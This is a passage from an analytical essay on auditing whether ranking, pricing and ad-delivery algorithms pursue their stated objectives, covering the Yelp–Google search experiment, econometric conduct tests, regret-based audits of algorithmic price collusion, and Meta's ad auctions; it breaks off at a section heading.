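When someone searches for a local business, such as a pediatrician in New York, Google shows a box of businesses with ratings from its own review service. In 2015, Tim Wu of Columbia University, Michael Luca of Harvard and three employees of the review site Yelp replaced the box's contents with results that Google's ranking algorithm had selected from across the web, including Yelp. This let them construct an alternative without judging relevance themselves.

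Researchers in a study paid for by Yelp showed the two versions to 2,690 people, who were 45% more likely to click on the one that included competitors, according to NDTV's *Study Suggests That Google Has Its Thumb on Scale in Search*. Kim and Luca later developed the argument in a journal article, *Product Quality and Entering Through Tying* (2019), asking whether dominant platforms use their main product to promote weaker ones.

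Critics attacked several of the experiment's assumptions. Ingram (2015), in *Why Yelp's anti-competitive case against Google is weak at best*, doubted that clicks measure satisfaction. Google designed the box to answer questions directly, so someone who doesn't click may have found what they wanted. The objection is serious, but it also weakens evidence in Google's favour. When the FTC closed its investigation in 2013, it cited click data as a sign that users benefited from Google's own content.

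Researchers can rely less on clicks by collecting other measures. In an experiment on AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's results, researchers recorded how quickly users left the pages they clicked on and surveyed them afterwards. ProMarket reports that they found no measurable improvement in how users rated search quality.

A second objection, made in *Local Search Quality* (Curto Millet, Lewis and Stoddart, 2022), is that the control group saw a degraded version of Google's box. If so, some of the 45% may reflect a poor imitation rather than Google's choice of content. Curto Millet worked for Google and his co-authors for economic consultancies.

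*Local Search Quality* (Curto Millet, Lewis and Stoddart, 2019), an earlier paper by the same three economists, says that Google excluded Yelp's reviews because Yelp had sent it a cease-and-desist notice. The FTC had investigated allegations that Google copied reviews and star ratings from competitors to improve its own services, and Google promised to let websites opt out. If Yelp objected only to copying, the notice might not have prevented Google from showing links to Yelp's pages. The text of the notice would help settle this, but more click data would not.

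De la Mano, Lewis and Leyden, in *Focus on the Evidence*, called the testing method invalid. Wright (2017), in *Dissecting Professor Wu and Yelp's Local Search Study*, disputed that the study was a randomized controlled trial. He also argued that a company shouldn't be liable for an improvement just because someone can imagine a better one. His argument is about antitrust law, but it also shows how strong a claim "maximizes" is. One feasible box that serves users better is enough to refute the claim that Google maximizes relevance, but not the claim that Google added its box to make results more relevant, or that the box did so.

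If the control box was faithful, the experiment is good evidence that Google's box didn't attract as many clicks as it could have. Rejecting the relevance hypothesis also requires the assumptions about clicks and legal constraints, and the researchers had not established either beyond dispute.

### Testing the excuses

In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that scientists could protect a central theory by changing auxiliary assumptions, provided the change predicted something new and at least some of the new predictions came true. Le Verrier's proposal of an unseen planet to explain the motion of Uranus met this standard, because astronomers used it to find Neptune. He also predicted an unseen planet near Mercury, but that prediction failed.

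Google's defences can be judged in the same way. If Google puts its own services first because users prefer them, users should usually click on them, but for "email" they didn't. If a cease-and-desist notice explains the missing Yelp reviews, Google should have been willing to show reviews from sites that had sent no notice. A defence that makes no further predictions would only protect the original claim from refutation.

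Lakatos, however, set no deadline for abandoning a failing research programme. He accepted that it might recover, and that scientists could reasonably stay with it in the meantime. This may be tolerable in physics, but a regulator can't wait indefinitely to see whether later evidence supports a company's explanation.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, puts the emphasis on the test. In her account, evidence supports a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have exposed the claim as false if it were. She applies this to auxiliary assumptions as well, breaking a large question into small ones and testing for one error at a time. "The site does not maximize relevance" is itself a claim that needs severe testing. In the Bayesian example, a site that does maximize relevance would fail the prediction 23% of the time when the assumptions are 60% likely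 to hold, and about 7% of the time when they are 95% likely. (Mayo herself wouldn't assign probabilities to the assumptions. She would ask how reliably each check detects the error it is meant to detect.)

An auditor can preregister the auxiliary assumptions by publishing them, with a check for each, before collecting data. Inviting the operator to comment at that stage makes it harder for the operator to introduce a new assumption after an unwelcome result. For instance, if Google had said in advance that a box could succeed without a click, the Yelp researchers could have added a survey. The list may still be incomplete, and the operator may decline to comment.

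A negative control, a comparison in which the suspected cause is absent, can catch problems that nobody listed, because any difference must come from something else. In the Yelp experiment, a third group could have seen an exact copy of Google's live box through the researchers' software. If that group clicked less than people using the ordinary page, the software would be at least partly responsible. In Waldfogel's study of Amazon's rankings over time, the other major brands served as a negative control.

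When an auditor can't verify an assumption, sensitivity analysis shows how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Amazon's ebooks sold only half as well as others at the same rank and price. Missing loans could explain this gap only if Amazon's titles had at least as many missing loans as recorded sales. A reader who knows the subscription business can judge whether that is plausible.

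### When "relevance" can mean anything

None of these remedies works if the operator can redefine relevance after every failure. Sullivan defended Google partly by saying that a ranking algorithm is ultimately an opinion. This is true in the sense that no search has a single correct ranking. But if relevance means whatever order the algorithm produces, the claim that Google ranks by relevance is true of every possible ranking, which makes it as empty as an objective that awards 1 for whatever a system does.

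An FTC staff report on Google's treatment of comparison-shopping sites provides a less extreme case. According to MarTech's *FTC Report*, Google demoted competing sites and its test users disliked the new results. Their feedback became "slightly positive" only after Google had adjusted the algorithm at least four times and changed the ranking criteria. Engineers often revise a feature until users like it, so the revisions alone don't prove bad faith. But if Google was committed to the demotion from the start and changed everything else until the feedback improved, the final feedback is weak evidence of whether Google demoted those sites to improve relevance.

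An auditor can find out how much a claim rules out by asking the operator, before the test, which rankings would contradict it. "We maximize the probability that a logged-in customer books within 30 days" rules out many rankings, while "We provide the best overall experience" rules out almost none unless the operator says how it measures experience. If the operator can't name any result that would count against its claim, an audit can neither refute the claim nor support it.

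The auditor may still be able to test a narrower claim. Google told Sullivan that it "never artificially favors" its own services in ordinary results, but "artificially" is open to wide interpretation. The claim that ownership has no effect on a result's position is much less open to interpretation. So is a booking site's claim that fees don't affect its rankings, which an auditor can test without first agreeing with the site on what relevance means.

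## Should an objective be tested alone or against a rival?

An auditor's measure of relevance is never exactly right. If the auditor derives precise predictions from it and collects enough data, the site's behaviour will conflict with them, even if the site does rank by relevance. The auditor can instead ask whether relevance fits better than a named rival, such as revenue. Testing one candidate alone is called model assessment, and comparing two is called model selection. Economists have studied the difference because they often test hypotheses about firms' conduct, such as whether firms compete or collude, without seeing the firms' costs.

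### Prices without costs

A price is the marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit) plus a markup. Researchers usually see prices and quantities but not costs, so a high price could mean collusion or expensive production. *Advances in Testing for the Nature of Competition* (Sinkinson, 2023) traces attempts to distinguish these explanations back to the early 1980s.

Researchers usually begin by estimating demand, including how many customers a seller would lose by charging more. In the simplest case, the most profitable markup is the number of customers divided by the number the seller would lose per extra dollar. In an invented example, a chain of car washes charges $10 in towns where it has no rival. It has 4,000 customers there and would lose 1,000 of them by charging a dollar more, so its most profitable markup is $4. In towns with one rival, each firm charges $8 and has 3,000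 customers. If either charged a dollar more, it would lose 1,500 customers, 1,000 of them to the other. A competing chain would count all 1,500 as lost and choose a markup of $2. Colluding firms would count only the 500 who leave both of them and choose a markup of $6.

| Town | Price | Markup and implied cost under competition | Markup and implied cost under collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | $10 | $4, $6 | $4, $6 |
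| One rival | $8 | $2, $6 | $6, $2 |

In any single town, both candidates fit the price perfectly if the researcher assumes the right cost for each. But a nearby rival shouldn't change what the chain spends on water and soap. Collusion would fit the prices across towns only if costs were $4 lower wherever there is a rival, so the researcher can reject it.

The presence of a rival is an instrument here, a variable that affects markups but is unrelated to the costs the researcher can't observe. It would not be valid if rivals tended to open where wages were low. Researchers also use rivals' costs, the characteristics of competing products and local incomes as instruments.

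Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Firm Conduct*, express this reasoning as a falsifiable restriction, building on work by Steven Berry and Philip Haile. Let Δ₀ be the true markup and Δₘ the markup under candidate model *m*. After adjusting for observed costs, let Δ₀ᶻ and Δₘᶻ be the parts of these markups that the instruments *z* predict. The data falsify the model unless

E[(Δ₀ᶻ − Δₘᶻ)²] = 0

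In words, the average squared difference between the two predicted markups must be zero. Nobody observes Δ₀, but we can use prices to recover the part that the instruments predict. The instruments are unrelated to unobserved costs, so any price change they predict must come from markups.

### Two null hypotheses

The assessment test that Duarte and colleagues examine is based on a 1949 method by Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin. The researcher subtracts the candidate's markup from the price *p* and regresses the implied cost on the instruments:

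p − Δₘ = zπₘ + eₘ

The null hypothesis is πₘ = 0, meaning that implied costs don't vary with the instruments. The researcher tests each candidate separately and may reject all of them or none.

The selection test comes from a 2002 paper by Douglas Rivers and Quang Vuong. Let Qₘ be the candidate's lack of fit, which here equals the average squared difference in the falsifiable restriction. The null hypothesis is Q₁ = Q₂, meaning that the candidates fit equally well or equally badly. With *n* observations, the test statistic is

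T = √n × (Q̂₁ − Q̂₂) / σ̂

where the hats mark estimates and σ̂ measures the noise in the difference. At the 5% level, a value above 1.96 favours candidate 2 and a value below −1.96 favours candidate 1. The test can't reject both.

Suppose the car-wash researcher misjudges demand in towns with a rival, and thinks a car wash that raised its price by a dollar would lose 2,000 customers rather than 1,500, with the extra 500 going to the rival. The markup under competition is then $1.50, so the implied cost is $6.50 in towns with a rival but $6 in towns without one. Competition, the true model, now leaves an unexplained gap of 50 cents between the two groups of towns, while collusion still leaves a gap of $4.

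If costs vary between towns with a standard deviation of $1, and the researcher has data on ten towns of each kind, the assessment test rejects competition only about a fifth of the time. With 100 towns of each kind it rejects competition more than nine times in ten, and with 1,000 almost always. It also rejects collusion. The selection test instead compares the sizes of the errors. The lack of fit (a quarter of the squared gap, with equal numbers of both kinds of town) is about 0.06 for competition and 4 for collusion, so more data make it clearer that competition is nearer the truth.

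Duarte and colleagues prove the general version of this result. As noise falls, the assessment test becomes more likely to reject both candidates if both are misspecified, even when one describes the firms' conduct correctly. The selection test can still choose the correct one if the errors in demand are not too large. In one of their examples, the true conduct is monopoly and the rival is perfect competition, under which markups are zero. The test favours monopoly in large samples only if the mean squared error in its predicted markups is smaller than the mean square of the true predicted markups.

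They compare assessment to asking whether the evidence falsifies a model "beyond any reasonable doubt", and selection to asking which model a "preponderance of the evidence" supports. Because some misspecification is likely, they consider the first standard unrealistic for studies of conduct. Markups are hard to measure. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.3 between revenue-based and quantity-based markups estimated from French manufacturers' production data.

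### Data that cannot separate the candidates

The selection test is unreliable if the instruments can't falsify either candidate, because both then fit perfectly and T no longer follows its usual distribution. This problem, called degeneracy, arises if both candidates imply nearly the same markups as the true model, or if the instruments hardly affect markups. Instruments too weak to distinguish the candidates leave the test with almost no power. The car-wash researcher would have this problem if the supposed rival were 100 miles away.

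Whether an instrument is weak depends on the candidates. *Learning Firm Conduct* (Dearing, Magnolfi and colleagues, 2024) considers sellers who multiply their costs by a fixed number. A rival's costs don't affect such a seller's price, so a researcher can't use them to tell whether the seller doubles or triples its own costs. The researcher can instead use variation in a tax that the seller pays on each unit.

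Dearing and colleagues used tax instruments to compare two candidate pricing rules for marijuana shops in Washington State from 2014 to 2017. The first was Bertrand-Nash pricing, in which each shop chooses its most profitable prices given its rivals' prices. The second was "Keystone" pricing, an old jewellers' rule of charging twice the cost, and it fitted better. An auditor who compares only sophisticated objectives could miss a simple rule like this.

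Duarte and colleagues provide a diagnostic for weak instruments, an F-statistic that researchers report alongside T. With two to nine instruments, the rate of false rejections can't exceed 7.5% in a test at the 5% level, so the main danger is low power. In their example, a test with two instruments gives a T of 0.54, which looks like a tie. If F is below 6.6, the instruments don't meet even a 50% target for power under the best conditions, and the apparent tie is almost uninformative.

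### Who sets the price of yogurt?

Duarte and colleagues applied both tests to 205,123 observations of yogurt sales in 1,309 US stores in 2010. They considered five models of how manufacturers and retailers set prices, all from a 2007 study by Sofia Villas-Boas. The assessment test rejects any model with a statistic above 5.99.

| Model | How prices are set | Assessment statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Zero wholesale margin | Retailers set prices, buy at cost and pay manufacturers a fixed fee | 315 |
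| Zero retail margin | Manufacturers set retail prices and pay retailers a fixed fee | 575 |
| Linear pricing | Manufacturers set wholesale prices, then retailers set retail prices | 398 |
| Hybrid | Like linear pricing, but retailers also control production of their own brands | 396 |
| Wholesale collusion | Manufacturers maximize their joint profit | Ruled out beforehand |

Wholesale collusion was ruled out because it implied negative costs for 32% of observations. The assessment test then rejected all four remaining models. The selection test favoured zero retail margin over each of the other three, both with instruments based on the numbers of a firm's own and rival products and with instruments based on local age and income.

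Two other sets of instruments were weak for some or all of the comparisons. The test rejected only one of the four models when it used rivals' transport costs, and none when it used measures of how many similar products were on sale. Duarte and colleagues accept a model only if the sets of instruments don't conflict and all the strong ones support it. By this rule, they concluded that manufacturers set retail prices, whereas Villas-Boas had favoured the model with zero wholesale margin.

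The winning model had the largest assessment statistic, 575. That statistic divides a model's error by its noise, so a model with little noise can fail by a wider margin than a noisier model that is further from the truth. Researchers therefore shouldn't rank candidates by how badly they fail an assessment test.

The evidence for the winner was mixed. With rivals' transport costs as the instrument, the direct comparison narrowly favoured zero wholesale margin over zero retail margin (|T| = 1.99), and the instrument was not weak for that pair. The difference was no longer significant after the procedure adjusted for comparing several models.

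### Relevance against revenue

An auditor can make the same comparison for a hypothetical booking site. The auditor estimates how often people would book each hotel if it were listed first, and knows the fee each hotel pays per booking. A site that maximizes relevance would rank hotels by expected bookings, while one that maximizes revenue would rank them by expected bookings times the fee.

Only pairs of hotels that the two candidates rank in opposite orders can help the auditor choose between them. Suppose the auditor collects 1,000 such pairs, each from a separate search, and the site puts the more relevant hotel first in 700. The assessment test rejects both candidates, even if the auditor allows for random swaps in 5% of pairs. Relevance mispredicts 300 pairs and revenue mispredicts 700, but swaps would account for only about 50. The selection test checks whether the two candidates are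 right equally often. Since 700 is more than 12 standard errors above 500, relevance clearly fits the site's behaviour better.

If almost all hotels paid the same fee, the auditor might find only 12 disputed pairs in 10,000 searches. A site that put the more relevant hotel first in 70% of disputed pairs would then produce a significant result only about a quarter of the time. The thousands of pages on which the candidates agree wouldn't help distinguish them, but changing some hotels' fees would create more disputed pairs to test.

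Selection is the wrong test, though, for a site that has promised to ignore fees. An assessment test can reject the hypothesis that the site keeps its promise, without any measure of relevance. A selection test might favour relevance over revenue because the site gives fees only a small weight, even though any weight breaks the promise.

### The best of several wrong candidates

A selection test can pick a winner even if every candidate is false. In the booking example, relevance beat revenue although it was wrong about three disputed pairs in ten. Bayesian beliefs have the same limitation. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) note in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* that an observer's beliefs only rank the hypotheses on the list. Even if nearly all the probability ends up on one hypothesis, the observer has learned only that the others are worse, and the true explanation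 may not be on the list.

The winner may also depend on the instruments. Duarte and colleagues give an example in which firms compete by choosing quantities, but the researcher compares perfect competition with price competition. Using rivals' costs as instruments would favour perfect competition, while using product characteristics could favour price competition. This conflict would alert the researcher that both models may be wrong, so Duarte and colleagues advise against pooling all the instruments in one test.

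Research on rent-setting software shows why the choice of candidate objectives matters. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) compares joint and individual profit maximization as models of how landlords using the same software set rents. For 2009 to 2017, the joint model fitted significantly better for both main programs, with test statistics of 2.67 and 2.93. But pooling information may also change the rents landlords charge, even if they don't collude. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) aims to distinguish this third possibility from collusion.

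The best remedy is to report both tests and the size of each candidate's error. If the winner of a selection test also survives an assessment test with good power, the auditor has much stronger evidence for it than from the win alone. If the assessment test rejects the winner, the size of the error matters. In a huge sample, an unexplained gap of 50 cents may come from a small mistake about demand, whereas a gap of $3 would suggest that a better candidate is missing.

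Researchers can also work out how far they would have to relax a rejected model's assumptions. *The Markup falsification Adaptative Set* (2026) relaxes the assumptions of a standard markup model just enough that the data no longer falsify it, then reports the range of markups that remain possible. In its application, the finding that prices exceeded marginal costs still held, but conclusions about how markups had changed over time did not.

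### Testing one behaviour by itself

Assessing a single candidate is harder when the system acts partly at random and reacts to what has already happened. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a test for this situation. The hypothesis must give the probability of each possible action at every step. In their illustration, an agent chooses among three actions five times:

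| Step | Hypothesised probabilities of actions 1, 2, 3 | Action chosen | Its probability divided by the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 |

No single choice refutes the hypothesis, because every chosen action had some probability under it. The last column is one of the scores that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy use, and it averages 0.47. If the hypothesis were true, the expected average would be 0.81, and the average would be 0.47 or less only about 0.3% of the time, so even these five choices are strong evidence against it.

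Calculating such probabilities exactly is impractical for long interactions. Instead, the algorithm uses the hypothesis to generate many artificial sequences of actions, scores them and estimates how unusual the real sequence is. It can combine several scores, because a false hypothesis may do well on any one of them. In simulations with randomly generated choice probabilities, a score based only on how often each action occurred was very poor at detecting false hypotheses, since the frequencies evened out over time. With better scoring methods, the test was often close to 100% accurate.

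When agents adapted to the other player, the test usually kept true hypotheses but failed to reject many false ones, because the other player never triggered the behaviour that the hypothesis got wrong. The test caught considerably more false hypotheses when the other player acted at random, which brought out more of the agent's behaviour. An auditor who only watches ordinary users may similarly miss how a system treats unusual ones.

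### Testing or estimating

Researchers can also estimate a firm's conduct as a number. In a common version, 0 means the firm cares only about its own profit, and 1 means it values a rival's profit as much as its own. In the car-wash example, the researcher who misjudged demand would estimate one third instead of the true value of 0, because one third makes the implied costs equal in all towns. The selection test, using the same faulty demand estimates, would still favour competition over collusion.

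Lorenzo Magnolfi and Christopher Sullivan compared testing with estimation in *A Comparison of Testing and Estimation of Firm Conduct* (2022), which Calder-Wang and Kim cite to explain why they mainly tested. An estimate is directly sensitive to mistakes about demand or costs, while a pairwise test only has to show which candidate is nearer. Estimates between 0 and 1 also match no specific model of conduct. *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (2024) describes an older criticism by Kenneth Corts, that such estimates can be inaccurate if the firms' behaviour lies outside the family of models that the number describes.

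Calder-Wang and Kim accept that estimation may be better when the exact value matters. An auditor who wants to know whether a booking site is closer to maximizing relevance or revenue can use a selection test. If a regulator needs to know how much weight the site gives to fees, the auditor has to estimate that weight and should report how much the estimate changes under other plausible measures of relevance.

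## Can data show that a pricing algorithm is not colluding?

Economists use conduct tests to choose between models of a whole market. A regulator may instead want to check one seller's pricing algorithm. Such algorithms can keep prices above the competitive level even if nobody designed them to and the sellers never communicate. Researchers call this algorithmic collusion, though they disagree about which cases count.

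### High prices without an agreement

Much of the research concerns Q-learning, in which an algorithm keeps a table of estimated values for its possible actions and updates it from experience. In a 2020 simulation by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, two Q-learning sellers competed on price, each programmed only to maximize its own profit. At the competitive price, neither seller could gain by changing its price alone. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) reports that the sellers typically captured about 70% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits.

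These algorithms used both sellers' previous prices to set their own, and they scored each price by its immediate profit plus estimated future profit. By trial and error, each could learn that cutting its price led to a period of low prices from both sellers, so keeping the price high was more profitable in the long run than cutting it to gain sales.

Algorithms that take no account of past prices can't learn to punish a price cut, but they can still reach high prices by mistake. They treat the profit from each price as if it came from a fixed distribution, when it also depends on the rival's price. If both sellers tend to cut prices together, each underestimates what it would gain by undercutting alone. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, found that this kind of collusion disappeared when the sellers updated their prices at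 independent random times. Collusion between algorithms that could see each other's current prices was much more robust.

How often this happens in real markets is uncertain. Conjeaud and colleagues cite work in which Q-learning algorithms did not collude when researchers had trained them outside the market where they would operate. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations with a single local competitor, where margins rose when both rivals adopted pricing software but not when only one did. This suggests that the software weakened competition but does not show how.

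A Q-learning seller's code contains no instruction to collude, and US law generally requires evidence of an agreement. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, therefore propose using each seller's data to test whether the seller is responding in its own interest to the market, including its rivals' prices. Any seller can meet this standard, whatever its rivals do. By their definition, a seller that meets it is not colluding, even if its prices rise and fall with everyone else's. Hotels in a business district, for example, may all charge more during the week because demand is higher.

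### Two kinds of regret

The audit measures regret, the extra profit per round that a seller would have earned under a different pricing rule if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. For calibrated regret, also called swap regret, the alternative rule replaces each price with another wherever it occurs, for example every 10 with an 8 and every 12 with an 11. If the seller charged *pₜ* in round *t*, its unit cost is *c*, and a price *p* would have sold *xₜ(p)* units, then over *T* rounds

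calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/*T*) × Σₜ [(σ(*pₜ*) − *c*) × *xₜ*(σ(*pₜ*)) − (*pₜ* − *c*) × *xₜ*(*pₜ*)]

where σ is the replacement rule. Best-in-hindsight regret is a weaker measure, because it compares the seller's profit only with what it would have earned by charging one price throughout.

Hartline and colleagues give an example of collusion that the weaker measure misses. Buyers value each of two products at anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The first seller, whose unit cost is 0.1, can recognize buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which is also the second seller's price. It earns about 0.178 per buyer, slightly more than the 0.177 it could have earned with the best single price, so it has no best-in-hindsight regret. But replacing every 0.66 with 0.60 would have raised its profit by about 0.013 per buyer.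 Its calibrated regret is therefore positive, so that measure detects the collusion.

The first seller in this example has private information about buyers, but the weaker measure can fail even without such information. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, which refines the audit, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) construct a market in which one seller steers a rival's learning algorithm into high prices for a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would in any competitive outcome, and each seller's best-in-hindsight regret shrinks towards zero.

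If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks towards zero, the market approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could gain by replacing any of its prices with another. Nisan and Zerah prove that two such sellers in the type of market that Calvano's team simulated will almost always charge within two price steps of the competitive price.

### What the seller has to record

For each round, the seller's algorithm records the probability it gave to each price, the price it drew and the quantity sold. The auditor needs neither the source code nor the rivals' data. Economists' conduct tests rely on outside events that shift markups, but this audit uses the seller's own random price changes instead.

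Suppose the algorithm charges 8 with a probability of 10% and sells 70 units whenever it does. The auditor enters 70 ÷ 0.1 = 700 for each round with a price of 8 and zero for every other round. These entries average about 70 over all rounds. Dividing sales by the price's probability in each round keeps the estimate unbiased even if the algorithm charges 8 more often when demand is weak.

The 2024 audit required the algorithm to have some chance of choosing each possible price in every round. A seller could comply by choosing its price at random in a small share of rounds, but it might have good reasons to avoid some prices, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. The 2025 version drops this requirement and makes the least favourable assumption about prices the seller never tries. Since raising a price can't increase demand, the seller would sell at most as much at an untried price as at the next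 lower price it might have charged, and the auditor assumes it would sell exactly that much. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that every customer would buy. The regret calculated this way is called pessimistic regret, and it is the highest regret consistent with the record.

This test puts the burden of proof on the seller. If a shop always charges 10 and sells 40 units, the auditor would assume that it could also sell 40 units at 12, so the shop would appear to be forgoing profit whatever its costs. It would fail even if 10 was its best price, because it had never charged more and so had no data showing that sales would fall.

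The auditor sets a tolerance *r* and passes the seller if its estimated regret, plus a margin for statistical error, is at most 2*r*. With enough data and a 95% confidence level, a seller passes at least 95% of the time if its pessimistic regret at its true cost is *r* or less. It fails at least 95% of the time if its pessimistic regret is 2*r* or more at every cost the auditor considers possible. As in an equivalence test, a pass is positive evidence that any violation is small.

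The method can require an enormous amount of data. With ten possible prices up to $1, a tolerance of 5 cents per round and a probability of at least 1% for every price, the formula in both papers gives about 6.8 billion rounds. Hartline and colleagues accept that the method is better suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

A pass also applies only to the recorded period. If a seller tossed a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm and got the competitive one, the seller would pass. Hartline and colleagues prove that an auditor with only these records can't reliably estimate the algorithm's average regret over both outcomes of the toss.

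### When the auditor doesn't know the cost

Regret depends on the seller's unit cost, which the auditor may know only roughly. In an invented example, a seller charges 10 and sells 40 units a day, and the auditor knows from the seller's occasional experiments that a price of 8 would sell 70. The table leaves out the tolerance and the error margin.

| Assumed unit cost | Daily profit at a price of 10 | Daily profit at a price of 8 | Profit forgone by charging 10 | Verdict |
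|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 320 | 420 | 100 | Fail |
| 4 | 240 | 280 | 40 | Fail |
| 6 | 160 | 140 | None | Pass |

The lower price earns 160 − 30*c* more than the higher one, so the higher price is more profitable only if the cost *c* is above about 5.33. The auditor sets a range of possible costs and uses the one that gives the seller the lowest regret. A seller that charges the higher price and has a true cost of 2 would therefore fail if the range was 2 to 4, but pass if it was 2 to 6.

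Hartline and colleagues found the same effect in simulations. Two Q-learning sellers with no memory of past prices had unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and could choose among 19 prices. In most of the 100 runs, each a million rounds long, they ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65. The prices in the most profitable competitive outcome were 0.50 and 0.55.

The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, it fails if the auditor allows only costs close to 0.1 and passes if the range includes 0.3. (These verdicts leave out the error margin. At a 95% confidence level, the margin for a million rounds with so little experimentation would be about 150, so under the full rule the seller would fail at any cost.)

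Collecting more data would not solve this problem. Regret was still low at an assumed cost of 0.25 when the researchers calculated it from the true demand, with no estimation error. The test ruled out neither competitive pricing with a high cost nor pricing above the competitive level with a low cost. The seller did not have to lie for this to happen, because its algorithm had the correct cost from the start.

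Hartline and colleagues therefore combine two approaches from US antitrust law. Some practices, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, so a court doesn't have to examine their effects. Courts judge others by the rule of reason, a case-by-case inquiry into a practice's purpose, effects and market. Under the proposal, failing the audit would be illegal per se, but the regulator could first investigate the seller and its market to narrow the range of plausible costs. In the invented example, a pass would become a fail if the seller's accounts showed that its cost was no higher than 4. The regulator could also require outside suppliers of pricing software to log the costs that sellers enter.

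Even a careful inquiry into costs may not produce the single figure the audit needs, because the method assumes that a seller's unit cost is constant over time. That assumption fits petrol stations poorly, for example, because their wholesale prices keep changing.

### Should failing the audit be illegal in itself?

The argument for a per se rule is that sellers can easily comply. Algorithms with vanishing calibrated regret already exist, and a seller that fails to comply is either forgoing profit or keeping too few records to show that it isn't. Hartline and colleagues argue that a profit-seeking seller has no good business reason to use an algorithm that optimizes badly. They contrast their rule with San Francisco's ban on automated rent-setting, which also prohibits algorithms that would increase competition.

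But sellers can fail the audit without colluding. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, accepts that the audit can't distinguish a seller that deliberately leads prices upwards from one that posts a high price without knowing whether that price is good. He calls both "non-competitive", which is easier to defend than "collusive". A shop that simply charged twice its cost, the rule that best fitted Washington State's marijuana shops, could fail for the same reason.

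A seller can also fail such a test while pursuing its own profit very effectively. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market in which one seller uses a learning algorithm with vanishing calibrated regret. The other draws its prices from a fixed distribution and never reacts to its rival, so it can't threaten to punish a price cut. If the fixed distribution includes enough high prices, the learner's best response is to charge high prices too. Prices can then stay near the monopoly level, and neither seller would gain by switching to another algorithm.

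Hartline and colleagues reply that the second seller would fail the audit, and that prices can't stay above the competitive level if both sellers pass. This is a good defence of the audit as a way to keep prices down. However, the audit tests whether a seller maximizes its immediate profit, taking its rivals' prices as given. The second seller is maximizing its profit over the whole period, taking into account how its prices affect the learner. Pricing data can't determine whether that should be illegal.

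*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) argues that algorithms sustain high prices only if their designers coordinate the settings, and that algorithms with competitively chosen settings end up close to competitive prices. It would base the legal test on that coordination. A regulator would then investigate how the designers chose the settings, which requires evidence from inside the companies.

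Lawmakers have also proposed banning communication between pricing algorithms. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that a ban covering implicit signals would prohibit competitive algorithms as well. They construct games in which a player with vanishing calibrated regret, facing any of several common learning algorithms, inevitably picks up useful information from the pattern of play. They concede that these worst cases may not represent real markets, but the result is still a reason against a blanket ban.

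One proposal is a safe harbour for sellers whose algorithms pass a statistical test on data from real use. A seller whose algorithm fails would not automatically be liable. This suits the test better than a per se rule, because a failure can have innocent explanations. The protection would still depend on a well-supported estimate of the seller's cost. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, that auditing one seller's record at a time can miss coordination across sellers.

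## Can ad-delivery audits separate relevance from discrimination?

An advertiser on Facebook decides who may see its ad, but Facebook decides who does. The advertiser writes the ad, picks a target audience, sets a budget and states an aim, such as getting clicks or reaching as many people as possible. Whenever Facebook can show someone an ad, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Facebook's owner, Meta, uses to pick the winner:

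total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a given person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking the ad. Meta usually also sets the bid for each person, within the advertiser's budget.

In an invented example, an employer bids $10 per click for a job ad with a quality score of $0.02. Each cell gives the figure for a man, then for a woman.

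| Situation | Predicted click rate | Job ad's total value | Best rival ad's total value | Who sees the job ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions differ | 1.2%, 1.0% | $0.14, $0.12 | $0.13, $0.13 | Men only |
| Competition differs | 1.0%, 1.0% | $0.12, $0.12 | $0.11, $0.13 | Men only |
| Competition differs, but the ad is more popular with everyone | 1.2%, 1.2% | $0.14, $0.14 | $0.11, $0.13 | Both |

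A difference of 0.2 percentage points between men's and women's predicted click rates can produce an all-male audience, because each auction has only one winner. Rival bids vary from auction to auction, so real audiences are less extreme. Equal predictions can also produce an all-male audience if other advertisers pay more to reach women.

An operator can therefore blame a skewed audience on competition, or say that the ad was more relevant to the people who saw it. "Relevant" could mean that those people were better qualified for the job or just more likely to click. Researchers have tried to test these explanations separately.

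### Same audience, different ads

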